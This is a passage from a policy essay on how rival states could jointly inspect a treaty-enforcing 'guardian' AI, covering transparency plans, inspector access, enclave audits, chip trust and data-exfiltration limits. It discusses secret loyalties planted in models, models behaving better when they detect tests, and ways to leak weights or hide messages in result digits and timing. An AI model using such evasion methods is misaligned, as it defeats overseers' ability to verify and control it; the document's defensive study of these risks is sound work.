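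However, secret thresholds could hide capture. A guardian might open one party's shipments at 400 kg and another's at 600 kg, and nobody outside would know. To prevent this, the project could publish a commitment to its thresholds at the start of each year, then reveal them at the end and switch to new ones. The parties could then check whether the guardian had applied the same thresholds to everyone.

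This works only for thresholds that the project can change. If the guardian's satellites cannot detect a tunnel under three metres wide, revealing the limit would help smugglers until somebody built better satellites.

The guardian may have learned many of its thresholds from examples rather than written rules. If it learned to recognize suspicious factories this way, the line between suspicious and ordinary ones is in its weights, and anyone with a copy can find it by experiment. Publishing the weights therefore reveals those thresholds, even if the project's access rules require them to be kept secret.

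## Deciding who sees what: the public, inspectors and redacted reports

Someone has to check whatever a guardian project keeps from the public, such as its weights and detection thresholds. The founders must decide who these inspectors are, what they may examine, and how much of their findings they may make public.

### The AI 2040 plan

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) contains the most detailed design so far for dividing up access. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to develop frontier AI slowly and under joint supervision. Neither trusts the other, so they move nearly all AI chips into datacentres that both can audit (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). The scenario ends with something close to a guardian. Around 2040, once governments are confident that their AI systems have the intended goals, they give those systems the final say over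 nuclear weapons, so that an AI could refuse to launch them for somebody attempting a coup. The transparency rules cover frontier AI in general in the years before this handover, so applying them to a guardian project takes some inference.

The AI Futures Project's plan starts from three requirements. The two governments must be able to verify the deal without trusting each other, the weights must be safe from theft by governments, and the public must keep its access to frontier models, because people learn more from using a model than from reading test results. The plan then compares four options.

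| Option | Who sees the research | Estimated share of algorithms that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone sees nearly all code, experiments and documentation at once, but not the weights or some of the data | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors from both countries work inside a security boundary, and the public gets reports that both sides approve, possibly with redactions | 47% |
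| Algorithmic security | As above, but researchers and auditors may not leave or send anything out | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody does large-scale AI research | None, because there are no new algorithms |

The AI Futures Project, whose members are not security experts, calls these estimates very rough and would like such experts to make their own. Total transparency does not leak everything because some improvements are hard to transfer, such as a huge library of training tasks or software that suits only certain chips. Filtering still leaks nearly half because researchers go in and out and can remember methods.

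If the estimates are about right, filtering is a poor choice because it gives up most public scrutiny and reduces the leak by less than a third. To reduce the leak by four fifths, the project would have to confine its staff, and outsiders would then know too little to supervise the auditors inside. But this conclusion depends heavily on the estimate that filtering would leak 47%. If it leaked 25%, filtering would look like a sensible compromise.

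### What stays secret under total transparency

Even the most open option keeps some material from everyone. A datacentre where companies train models would sort its information into three databases:

- The opaque internal database holds the weights, the models' internal activity, some datasets and some training settings. No human may look at it directly, including the company's own researchers.
- The transparent internal database holds everything else, including the code, the prompts and the reasoning that models write out. Only people on the site can read it directly.
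- The public database records everything that enters or leaves. Anyone can request an item from the transparent internal database, or ask an AI to search it and write a report, and the answer then becomes public.

Outgoing data may not exceed about one megabyte per second, and the public bids for shares of that capacity. The limit is mainly meant to stop anyone from smuggling out weights. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take only about 12 days to leave. But everything that leaves is public, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as something else. If they made up 1% of the traffic, the theft would take more than three years. Astral Codex Ten says it would take decades, which would require a much larger model or a much lower limit.

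Members of the public could also buy computing time on the site and run experiments on half-trained models, as the companies' own researchers do. Separate datacentres would serve ordinary users, running only approved models and releasing only those models' answers.

A guardian project could copy much of this. Outsiders could experiment on the guardian without possessing it, and no founder's staff could steal the weights. The weak point is the datasets in the opaque database. Access to the training data has helped auditors of present models more than anything else, and a saboteur would try to put his examples in whichever datasets nobody is allowed to read. The AI Futures Project therefore seems too confident that total transparency would almost eliminate secret loyalties. It reasons that monitors from both countries would track every step of training and publish the record. A guardian's founders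 would need at least some inspectors who can read all the data.

### Why the plan favours openness

The AI Futures Project says the choice of who sees AI research depends mainly on whether one is more afraid of covert AI projects, which would benefit from leaks, or of bad regulation. The Project fears bad regulation more. If research stays secret, the only experts who can give officials up-to-date advice work for the companies those officials regulate. Showing the research to rival companies and selected academics would help, since a company gains by exposing a competitor's recklessness, but all the companies share an interest in weak regulation. Publication would let anyone write a risk analysis and would give courts evidence about whether a regulator was acting fairly.

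The plan's second argument is that immediate publication would leave companies little incentive to develop AI that reasons in a form no human can read. Many current models reason in readable text, which lets monitors check what they are doing. An unreadable design might give a company an advantage, but if the company had to publish the design immediately, competitors would share that advantage. Under filtered transparency, the company could keep the advantage and would have a motive to persuade the auditors that the design was harmless.

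Auditors may also share the bias they are supposed to find. The AI Futures Project imagines American companies training a political bias into their models and American officials ignoring it because they agree with it. Chinese auditors might be too busy to notice, or might not care. Similarly, if a guardian had five founders, two might keep quiet about a bias that benefited them both, and the other three might not have enough staff to find it.

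The AI Futures Project admits that its plan has several drawbacks. Covert projects would get most new algorithms. The group proposes discovering fewer of them by improving models mainly with more chips. Companies might avoid studying their own models' misbehaviour because they could not hide embarrassing results. Leading AI companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the arrangement.

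### Criticism of the plan

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes the most damaging criticism. Under Plan A, companies may research dangerous methods as long as they publish them, and governments then decide which ones to ban. Published descriptions of banned methods would accumulate, so a country that broke the deal could start using all of them at once. It would also have far more chips, because the plan lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. On the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better successors) about five times as fast. An explosion that would take a year without this growth could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

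The essay adds that publication would bring China level with the United States on algorithms. Its author is still sympathetic to the plan overall, and suggests in a footnote that an aligned AI might be able to enforce the bans indefinitely. A guardian could do that, but only after launch. Until then nobody would be there to enforce a ban, so a guardian project should not publish methods it intends to forbid.

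A different complaint, made in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that the plan does not explain how the two countries would settle a disagreement. The critic cites an episode in the scenario where a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. The research is public and alarms American experts but not Chinese regulators, and the two presidents threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The critic argues that countries sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes this way. A reply from the plan's side says that the team debated how much structure to impose, that well-informed bargaining would still be an improvement on today, and that the team would welcome a better procedure.

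In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project gives a related reply to the charge that a small elite would decide which research to allow. American and Chinese regulators would ban some research, but they would publish the evidence behind each ban. People could then judge the decision more easily, though they would have no part in making it. A guardian's founders can do better because they write their rules before they build anything. For instance, they could agree that an unresolved doubt about any of the six claims blocks the launch, and set a deadline for resolving it.

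Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the Chinese state could operate such a system at all. He argues that it directs companies and builds infrastructure well, but is poorly suited to independent auditing and to truthful disclosure about anything linked to its military. The objection is stronger for a guardian that enforces an arms treaty, since its work would largely involve military secrets. The founders could reduce the problem by building the guardian on a shared site with new staff, so that inspectors would examine the joint project's files rather than a national ministry's.

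### Kokotajlo's middle position

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, had proposed something more modest in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He used to think that openness would cause a race, which somebody careless or power-hungry would win. He changed his mind because he came to believe the race was happening anyway and secrecy would mostly keep the wrong people uninformed. He points out that the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He had also underestimated the danger that a few people with the first AGI would abuse their power, even if they began with good intentions.

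Under his compromise, the public would know what the latest systems can do and could watch and criticise the people making the major decisions. Scientists could study the models and criticise the safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The weights would stay closed so that terrorists could not get them.

Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their best internal test scores once their models pass certain thresholds, and to keep a public safety case up to date. They would let at least 10,000 outside researchers query every model still in use internally, under monitoring. Employees could criticise the safety case publicly without asking permission. He expects 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into looking for problems, though he says he is not confident about any particular set of policies.

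This is a reasonable minimum for what a guardian project should tell the public. It would show outsiders what the guardian can do, who approved it and why, while revealing little that a rival state's spies would not find out anyway. But it would not rule out a secret loyalty, since 10,000 researchers with only black-box access could all miss the same narrow one. So a smaller group has to see more than the public does.

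### METR's questionnaires

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, has tried being that smaller group. For its Frontier Risk Report, it questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about the risk of losing control of their models. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the project, describes it in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence.

METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk of misaligned AI, so its staff had to plan their argument before seeing the evidence. They could ask whether any models reasoned in a form that humans cannot read, and all four companies said no. They could not ask an open question such as "describe your training process in detail". A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether he knows of any unlocked doors.

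Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them. The companies could also redact whatever they chose, so for months only a handful of people at METR could see and discuss all the material. When they could finally talk to more colleagues, those colleagues raised many points they had not considered. In another exercise, a single METR employee tested one company's systems from the inside for three weeks. He had to hide his reactions in meetings with his own manager to avoid revealing how the test was going.

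The companies might describe all this differently, and they had real secrets to protect. But a small group working in isolation will miss things even if everyone involved is honest. If someone is cheating, he also learns what the inspectors suspect, because they must justify their questions beforehand.

METR (2026) had better terms for a narrower job, reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the full text and other material, and METR's published review discusses both the report's argument and the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk. Readers still cannot see the removed passages, but they can read an outsider's opinion of them.

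### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Britain spent much longer inspecting software from a supplier it did not fully trust. In November 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened an evaluation centre, which it owned, in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The evaluation centre's staff, about 40 people by 2018, needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. In later years the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved their programme of work. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the evaluation centre. The head of the NCSC chaired the board in the years covered here, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's head office was not interfering.

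In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board said the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Its *Annual Report 2019* (2019) was much less reassuring. In 2018 the centre had evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone and internet companies. But it could not confirm that the source code it examined was the code Huawei had used to build the software running in British networks.

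To confirm this, the centre itself has to build the program from the source code and compare the result with Huawei's version. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for that, because its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work and some of its tools could produce different results from the same input. Huawei managed a repeatable build of one product, but no British operator could install that version.

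The board concluded that it could give "only limited assurance" that the risks were manageable in the long term. The NCSC did not think Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Two years later, the *Annual Report 2021* (2021) recorded that Huawei had supplied eight builds that the centre could match to their source code, and had fixed every vulnerability reported to it. The board still found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software.

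Skilled inspectors with access to the source code had therefore gone eight years without establishing that the code in service was built from it, the equivalent of a guardian's origin claim. Their hundreds of discoveries were useful, but might not have applied to the code in service. A guardian's founders would face a harder version of this problem, because repeating a training run costs far more than rebuilding a program. Before training starts, they should require a process that others can check, since adding one afterwards may be impractical.

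The inspections also depended on Huawei's co-operation in small ways. In 2020 Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested. The letter that gave the centre's director authority over money and staff expired in December, and Huawei was late replacing it. A contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. The board was satisfied that the late deliveries did no harm, but they show how an inspected party could slow an inspection without refusing anything. A third country can also disrupt an inspection. American sanctions on Huawei reduced the centre's productivity and forced it to move into a new company.

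The board's reports are encouraging in that they show joint supervision does not have to produce a flattering verdict. Its members, including the Huawei executive, agreed unanimously on the conclusions in both 2019 and 2021, and they published their full analysis with no confidential annex.

### What EU inspectors can demand

METR depends on companies' consent, but the European Commission has not needed it since 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models took effect under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can require a company to supply documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model through queries or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model.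 It can also require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

That wording might be broad enough to cover weights and internal activity, but it does not mention them, so a company could dispute a demand for white-box access. Each demand must also state its purpose and reasons, so inspectors share some of METR's difficulty in asking about things they have not thought of. Officials must protect trade secrets, so the public will mostly see their conclusions and not their evidence.

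The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would probably not cover a guardian that enforced an arms treaty. Its fines would also do little to deter a nuclear power. The founders would need to write similar powers into their own treaty, replacing the Commission's right to withdraw a product with a right to block the guardian's launch.

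### Rules for inspectors and redaction

Every way of choosing inspectors requires trusting somebody, but some rules make it harder for one party to corrupt the process. Each of these rules can fail in a way the founders could notice.

| Rule | Purpose | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Rival parties inspect the project | Gives inspectors a reason to expose cheating | Two teams stop criticising each other's side, or a team mostly requests files unrelated to the six claims |
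| Inspectors serve fixed terms | Gives other parties less time to recruit them | Inspectors leave before they can use the tools well, or take jobs with a party they inspected |
| The project publishes its records after a fixed delay | Makes a saboteur expect later exposure | Release dates keep slipping |
| Any team may publish a dissent | Stops a majority from burying a warning | Inspectors complain privately or resign but never dissent, or dissents follow political quarrels instead of findings |
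| An outsider reviews redactions | Stops a party from hiding bad news | People who read the public version reach a more favourable verdict than people who read the full one |

Cotra thinks researchers at competing companies have the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to report a breach. Rival states should be at least as motivated, but they will also want to learn each other's secrets. Staff at the Banbury centre worked for a Huawei company but needed British clearance. This arrangement kept Huawei's code in a building that Huawei had approved. A guardian's founders could similarly let a rival choose the inspectors while the project controlled what they took away.

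Rotating inspectors makes them harder to corrupt but exposes secrets to more people. If an inspector has a 5% chance each year of being recruited by another party, the chance is about 40% over ten years but only 10% over two. But if a team of 20 is replaced every two years, 100 people see the secrets in a decade. If each has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 63%, compared with 18% for a single team that stays the whole decade. Clearing a recruit for the Banbury centre also typically took six months, a quarter of a two-year term. Staggered terms of perhaps four or five years look better. The inspectorate's auditors should change too. Ernst & Young audited the Banbury centre seven times in a row, and although there is no evidence that this did any harm, a new firm might have questioned things that Ernst & Young had got used to.

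Delayed publication works better for methods and old records than for weaknesses the guardian still has. Open models trail the frontier by only months, so releasing most algorithms a year or two late would give outsiders little. A description of a flaw should stay secret until the guardian no longer has that flaw. The project should publish a cryptographic commitment to each record when it is made, so that nobody can secretly edit the record before its release. But a captured guardian might already be powerful enough to prevent the release, so before the launch inspectors must see anything that could reveal capture.

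Giving each team a right to dissent need not reveal much. For each of the six claims, a team could publish a yes or no on whether it is satisfied. Six such answers carry only six bits of information, so no party could plausibly argue that they endanger a secret. The Banbury board's unanimous reports were blunt, but requiring unanimity lets each member soften the wording, and outsiders cannot tell how often that happened. A party might also dissent dishonestly to delay a launch it had come to regret. The founders should therefore treat a dissent as a reason for a deeper inspection with a deadline, and require the dissenting team to show its evidence to the other teams.

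Control over redaction may be the most important of these choices, because it determines whether outsiders learn about the rest. If the inspected party decides alone, as the companies did for METR's Frontier Risk Report, it can remove whatever embarrasses it. If both sides must approve a report, as in the AI 2040 plan's filtered option, either can block it. It would be better to let a party propose redactions, have a reader from a rival party review them, and require the inspectors to state publicly whether anything removed would change their conclusion. If the two sides cannot agree on a passage within, say, 30 days, it could be left out, and the published report could give its length and subject and note the disagreement.

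The founders can test this system by giving the full report to one panel of experts with clearance and the redacted version to another, then asking both how likely they think it is that somebody has captured the guardian. If the second panel regularly thinks capture is less likely, the redactions are removing evidence that matters.

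## Letting auditors work on the weights inside a sealed facility

If each founder sends its own inspectors, several rival states will need to study the guardian's weights, and none should leave with a copy. The inspectors also need to keep their test questions secret from the builders. An enclave might protect both the weights and the questions. Companies and government institutes have tried this with small models. A guardian would need a far larger enclave, which rival states would have to build and guard together.

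### An enclave audit, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out a procedure for a model's owner and an auditor who do not trust each other. With small changes, it would go like this for a guardian:

1. The builders publish a hash of the finished weights, which commits them to one version.
2. The parties agree on a test program. All of them read its code, because a dishonest program could copy the weights into its results. The inspectors can keep the test questions secret.
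3. A machine starts up with nothing secret on it. The chip hashes each piece of software as it loads, and the machine creates a new pair of encryption keys. Anyone can lock a file with the public key, but only this machine can unlock it.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the public key, using a secret key that its manufacturer built in. This signed statement is the attestation. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it approved.
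5. If everything matches, the builders send the weights and the inspectors send their questions, all encrypted for that machine.
6. The machine unlocks the files, checks the weights against the published hash and runs the tests.
7. It releases only the agreed result, such as a score, with a second attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the weights, the program and the questions. Then it erases everything and shuts down.

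The second attestation also commits the inspectors to the questions they asked. If they later claim to have asked harder ones, anyone who has the questions can check them against the hash.

In step 4, a party needs to know which hashes to expect. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) recommends software that anyone can rebuild from public source code, getting exactly the same file and therefore the same hash. A party can rebuild the software itself or leave it to others, since one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. Britain's Banbury centre spent years trying to rebuild Huawei's software from source code and get matching files.

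The builders may not want to show inspectors all the code that runs the guardian, because it could contain valuable methods. Trask, Messing and colleagues suggest that each side could hide parts of its code while the machine guarantees that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The inspectors would then know that the hidden code could not leak their questions, but not whether it changed the answers, for example by making the guardian behave better whenever a question looked like a test. Parties worried about capture should therefore insist on reading all of this code, at least inside the facility.

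### Which of the six claims an enclave audit supports

| Claim | What an enclave audit adds |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Nothing, since the machine tests weights and not the treaty text |
| Inputs | Nothing, unless training also took place on attested machines |
| Origin | It fixes which weights the inspectors tested, but not where they came from |
| Loyalty | It shows that the agreed tests ran on those weights, but the tests may still miss a loyalty |
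| Deployment | Strong support, if the guardian in service runs on machines that refuse any other weights |
| Updates | The parties can repeat the tests on every new version and compare results |

The procedure that Schnabl and colleagues describe has a further stage that covers deployment. The machine that serves users looks up the hash of the audited model and stops if the owner loads different weights. Each answer carries an attestation linking the question, the answer, the model and the audit result. A guardian could attach one to every ruling, and the losing party could check that the ruling came from the weights its inspectors had tested. The attestation covers only what reached the machine, so it would not reveal that the host had held back a report of its own violation.

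For the loyalty claim, the enclave prevents some kinds of cheating, such as swapping in a clean model for the day of the audit. It does not improve the tests, and auditors with good access to current models still miss many hidden behaviours. The inputs and origin claims need separate evidence, such as the results of re-running parts of the training.

### Trials from 2024 to 2026

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which used ordinary processors without the graphics chips that normally run AI. They compressed Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to fit the available memory and gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Most of this roughly 48-fold increase in cost came from the lack of a graphics chip. The same compressed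 model cost $2.61 on ordinary processors without an enclave, so the enclave only about doubled the cost.

The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the full version on the graphics chip scored 58.9%. Compression might also remove a rare behaviour, so inspectors looking for a secret loyalty should ask for the full weights.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working on other people's private data, had already run a pilot on graphics chips in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset for the institute's secret tests. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but transferring the files, running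 the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on the computation, even though everybody was on the same call.

Nothing in that pilot needed to be kept secret. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot that had secrets to protect. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from 2025, which ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested it with prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could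 see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

The 2026 technical report acknowledges three limitations. The evaluators could not inspect everything, because running the model entirely on public code would have taken Google too much engineering work. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system exactly, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, and Google also owned the model and ran the cloud. Cooperating organisations may accept this, but a state that suspected capture by the builders would have no reason to.

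Both pilots also gave evaluators only black-box access. The 2026 pilot kept the test questions secret, which an ordinary query service cannot do, but it let evaluators inspect the model no more deeply than such a service would.

The slowdown from running in protected mode looks like a minor problem. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured it on a machine with eight B200 chips, which are newer than the H100. With well-configured software, answering questions was only 1% to 3% slower. Standard software could be 30% to 40% slower until Asad and Grunseid fixed it. Training was 10% to 13% slower, so a 100-day run would take 110 to 115 days. The chips did their arithmetic at full speed, and the delays came from encrypting the commands sent to each chip and the traffic between chips.

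Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the confidential computing business, but their test was fair because they compared the same machine with the protection on and off. They did not measure traffic between machines. A guardian spread over thousands of machines would have a lot of it, so its slowdown could be larger. According to the 2026 pilot's technical report, the main bottleneck is now human coordination, especially legal agreements and code review. NIST, the American standards agency, has arranged to work with OpenMined on secure evaluations.

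### A data centre that rivals verify together

Two July 2025 reports on checking compliance with international rules for AI in general consider what states would need if they did not trust any company's cloud. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the states build, maintain and guard together. Each state's own data centres would produce commitments to the code, data and weights they use. Later, the state would send the files themselves to the neutral site, encrypted with keys from both sides so that neither could open them alone. Machines there would check the files against the commitments, run each side's tests and release the results.

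Both states would inspect the hardware as workers installed it. Afterwards, cameras, microphones and other sensors would monitor the hardware for tampering, and each chip would answer a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, which would make it hard to alter a chip unnoticed. A missed answer would not prove cheating, though, because AI chips often break down. The sensors could leak secrets if their readings were too detailed, so the states would have to agree on how much each sensor may record.

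Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. Devices outside the AI chips, such as equipment that makes commitments to all network traffic, might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy. New features inside the chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock with the new chips.

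Inspection would be easier in some ways for a guardian project. Its founders could put training and inspection on a shared site from the start, and they would not need to search each other's territory for hidden data centres to inspect the guardian. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify agreements to pool resources, because joint institutions normally give their members enough information. But most of the precedents involved much lower stakes than a system with military power over its founders.

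Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mainly from RAND, describe six largely independent ways to check how a state uses thousands of AI chips. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. They found a plausible answer to every technical difficulty they identified, but many of the answers exist only on paper. Among the things still missing are:

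- small clusters of computers that both sides can physically guard
- devices for intercepting traffic that both sides trust, and software that can tell from the traffic whether the machines did only the declared work
- tamper-proof enclosures for servers
- openly reviewed designs for the security features in chips, and manufacturers who will use them
- teams of attackers who test the whole arrangement

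Until there is much more progress on such problems, Baker and colleagues expect that a state could probably get around the technical checks. Methods that rely on people need less preparation. For instance, a guardian project could start protecting whistleblowers on its first day, and an engineer who had been told to plant a loyalty in the model might be the inspectors' best source.

### Whose chips to trust

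Attestation depends on the secret key inside each chip. The manufacturer vouches for these keys, so a dishonest manufacturer that kept copies could sign a false attestation for a machine running something else. *Double Blind Evals* assumes that the chip manufacturer and the cloud provider will not collude against the user. That assumption is reasonable for a commercial customer, but a government could order companies on its territory to collude. The trials that used graphics chips ran entirely on chips from American firms. If the guardian ran on them, China would be relying on American companies to certify the machine that decides whether America has broken the treaty.

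Trask and colleagues point out that the parts of a processor's software that outsiders cannot rebuild are the same for every customer, so a cloud operator cannot use them to single out a victim. This is less reassuring for a guardian, whose chips might arrive in one large order with a known destination. The buyers cannot simply look inside the chips either, because according to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

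People with physical access to the machines have already broken commercial enclaves. Harack and colleagues note that NVIDIA did not design the H100's protection to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A state hosting the facility would have the access and skill to carry out such attacks.

The founders can reduce this danger by guarding the site together, with staff from rival parties present whenever anyone touches the hardware. Tampering with a machine would be much harder in front of a rival's engineers than in a company's own datacentre. The host could still seize the building by force, so the facility might need a way to make the hardware useless if somebody removed it. Guards also cannot protect against chips that the manufacturer altered before delivery.

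Using chips from both sides addresses that problem. The inspectors could run every test on both American and Chinese chips, and investigate any difference too large to come from rounding, which varies with the order in which a chip does its sums. A cheat would then need to control both sets of chips to fake a good result. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that this arrangement makes secrets less safe, since one broken enclave is enough to leak the weights. If each set independently has a 10% chance of being rigged, there is a 1% chance that both are rigged, which would let somebody fake the result, and a 19% chance that at least one is rigged, which would let somebody steal the weights.

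With a trusted perimeter, the states instead protect the secrets by putting the untrusted chips inside an enclosure and controlling everything that crosses its boundary. The equipment on the boundary can be much simpler than an AI chip, so the states could make it together in an older factory or inspect it afterwards. Any weights that a rigged chip sent out would have to pass through equipment that both sides had checked. Harack and colleagues also ask whether two or three independently designed devices could monitor the same traffic and raise an alarm if their records differed.

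The perimeter alone would not stop a rigged chip inside it from giving false results. A guardian's founders should therefore combine the last two methods, using chips from both sides to make the results reliable and a perimeter to keep the weights in. This would cost more and take longer than renting an enclave from a cloud company, and no one has tested it against a determined state.

### How inspectors can check a warhead without seeing its design

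Arms control experts have worked on a similar problem for decades. A state that has promised to dismantle a nuclear warhead needs to show that the container holds a real one, but the radiation measurements that would prove it also reveal how the warhead is made. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments with an "information barrier". The detector takes the full measurement, and a simple computer compares it with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

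In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that a warhead is genuine without the instrument ever recording its secret design. If a beam of neutrons through a genuine warhead would add 300 counts at one spot on a detector, the owner secretly loads that spot with 700 counts beforehand, and loads every other spot with however many it needs to reach the same total of 1,000. A fake then produces a pattern, while a genuine warhead produces 1,000 counts everywhere, apart from random noise, so its image reveals nothing about the design.

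The owner might load the detector so that a fake passes. To prevent this, the owner prepares two detectors, and the inspector decides at random which one to use on the suspect object and which on a warhead already known to be genuine. An owner who loads one detector for a fake has a 50% chance of being caught each round, and about a 3% chance of getting through five rounds undetected.

An enclave is an information barrier for software, and for some purposes it works better than the barriers used for warheads. Comparing a warhead with a genuine one requires careful physics, whereas a hash shows whether two sets of weights are identical. Verifying that a guardian is loyal to the rules is much harder. Inspectors can take a warhead from a deployed missile and be fairly sure it is real, but they have no guardian already known to be loyal to use for comparison. They also have no short list of measurements,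 like the mass of plutonium, that would separate a sound guardian from a captured one. The green light would mean only that the guardian had passed the tests the parties thought of.

In both cases, the two sides also have to trust the instrument. The side being inspected worries that it will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that somebody has rigged it. With warheads, the parties can build several identical simple instruments and let the inspector choose some to use and others to take apart. The same idea could help a little with AI chips. Suppose one founder supplies 1,000 chips, and the others destroy 100 at random to examine their circuits. If 20 of the 1,000 are rigged, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one, but if only one is rigged, the chance falls to 10%. The examiners also need to recognise a rigged chip, and Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip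 with its design among the unsolved problems.

### Limits on outgoing data

Some results have to leave the facility, and a thief could hide stolen data among them. The time a theft takes is the file's size divided by the outgoing bandwidth the thief can misuse. The table shows this time for one terabyte of weights under the AI 2040 plan's limit (first row) and two stricter limits.

| Limit on outgoing data | If a thief can misuse the whole channel | If a thief can misuse 1% of it |
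|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 3.2 years |
| 1 gigabyte per day | 2.7 years | 274 years |
| 10 megabytes per day | 274 years | About 27,000 years |

The AI 2040 limit has to be high enough for the whole public to request research material. A guardian project could set a far lower limit without restricting its inspectors' reports, since ten megabytes a day is enough for more than a million words.

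A limit on volume protects only large files, though. An encryption key takes up 32 bytes, and two pages might be enough to explain an efficient training method or list the guardian's detection thresholds. The guardian's answers are also valuable because others can train a model on them. Muennighoff and colleagues trained theirs on 1,000 worked solutions. If each solution took up 20 kilobytes, a set that size could leave the facility in two days under the strictest limit in the table.

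Somebody therefore has to check what information leaves the facility, as well as how much. Fixed formats make this easier. A test score rounded to a whole percentage carries less than 7 bits. The same score printed to ten decimal places could carry about 40, and a reader would be unlikely to notice that the last digits were a hidden message. Results should also leave at fixed times, because a program could otherwise send a signal by finishing early or late. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's chips already restrict precise timers in protected mode for a related reason.

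A human or a trusted AI has to read any free-text report. A reader who works for the builders will learn what the inspectors suspect, and a saboteur could use this to hide the evidence. A reader from another founder would be better. Alternatively, the builders' reader could stay inside the facility, without contact with colleagues, until the audit ends.

### Room for open-ended investigation

The procedure in *Attestable Audits* suits fixed tests better than open-ended investigation, in which an investigator tries something and follows up odd results, as the researcher in New York did in the 2025 auditing game. If every party had to approve each new program before it ran, the investigation would be very slow. People spent nearly 27 minutes on the approval in the 2024 pilot, and at that rate 200 small experiments would need about 90 hours of meetings. The builders would also learn from each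 request what the inspectors were looking for.

A better arrangement would let the inspectors work freely inside the facility and control only what leaves it. They could examine the weights, write new tests, and retrain copies of the model without explaining why to anyone. They could also bring in their own AI tools, and the facility would protect those tools' weights from the builders in the same way. This work requires plenty of computing power on site.

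An inspector who has seen a clever method cannot erase the memory of it as a computer could. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors might send out a single bit for each judgement, perhaps by raising a flag visible from far away. Afterwards, the assessors might have to accept a ban of some years on working for any state or leading AI company. At the extreme, they might live at an isolated site for years, though Harack and colleagues doubt this would work except in a crisis that could end the agreement. Good inspectors might refuse even the employment ban.

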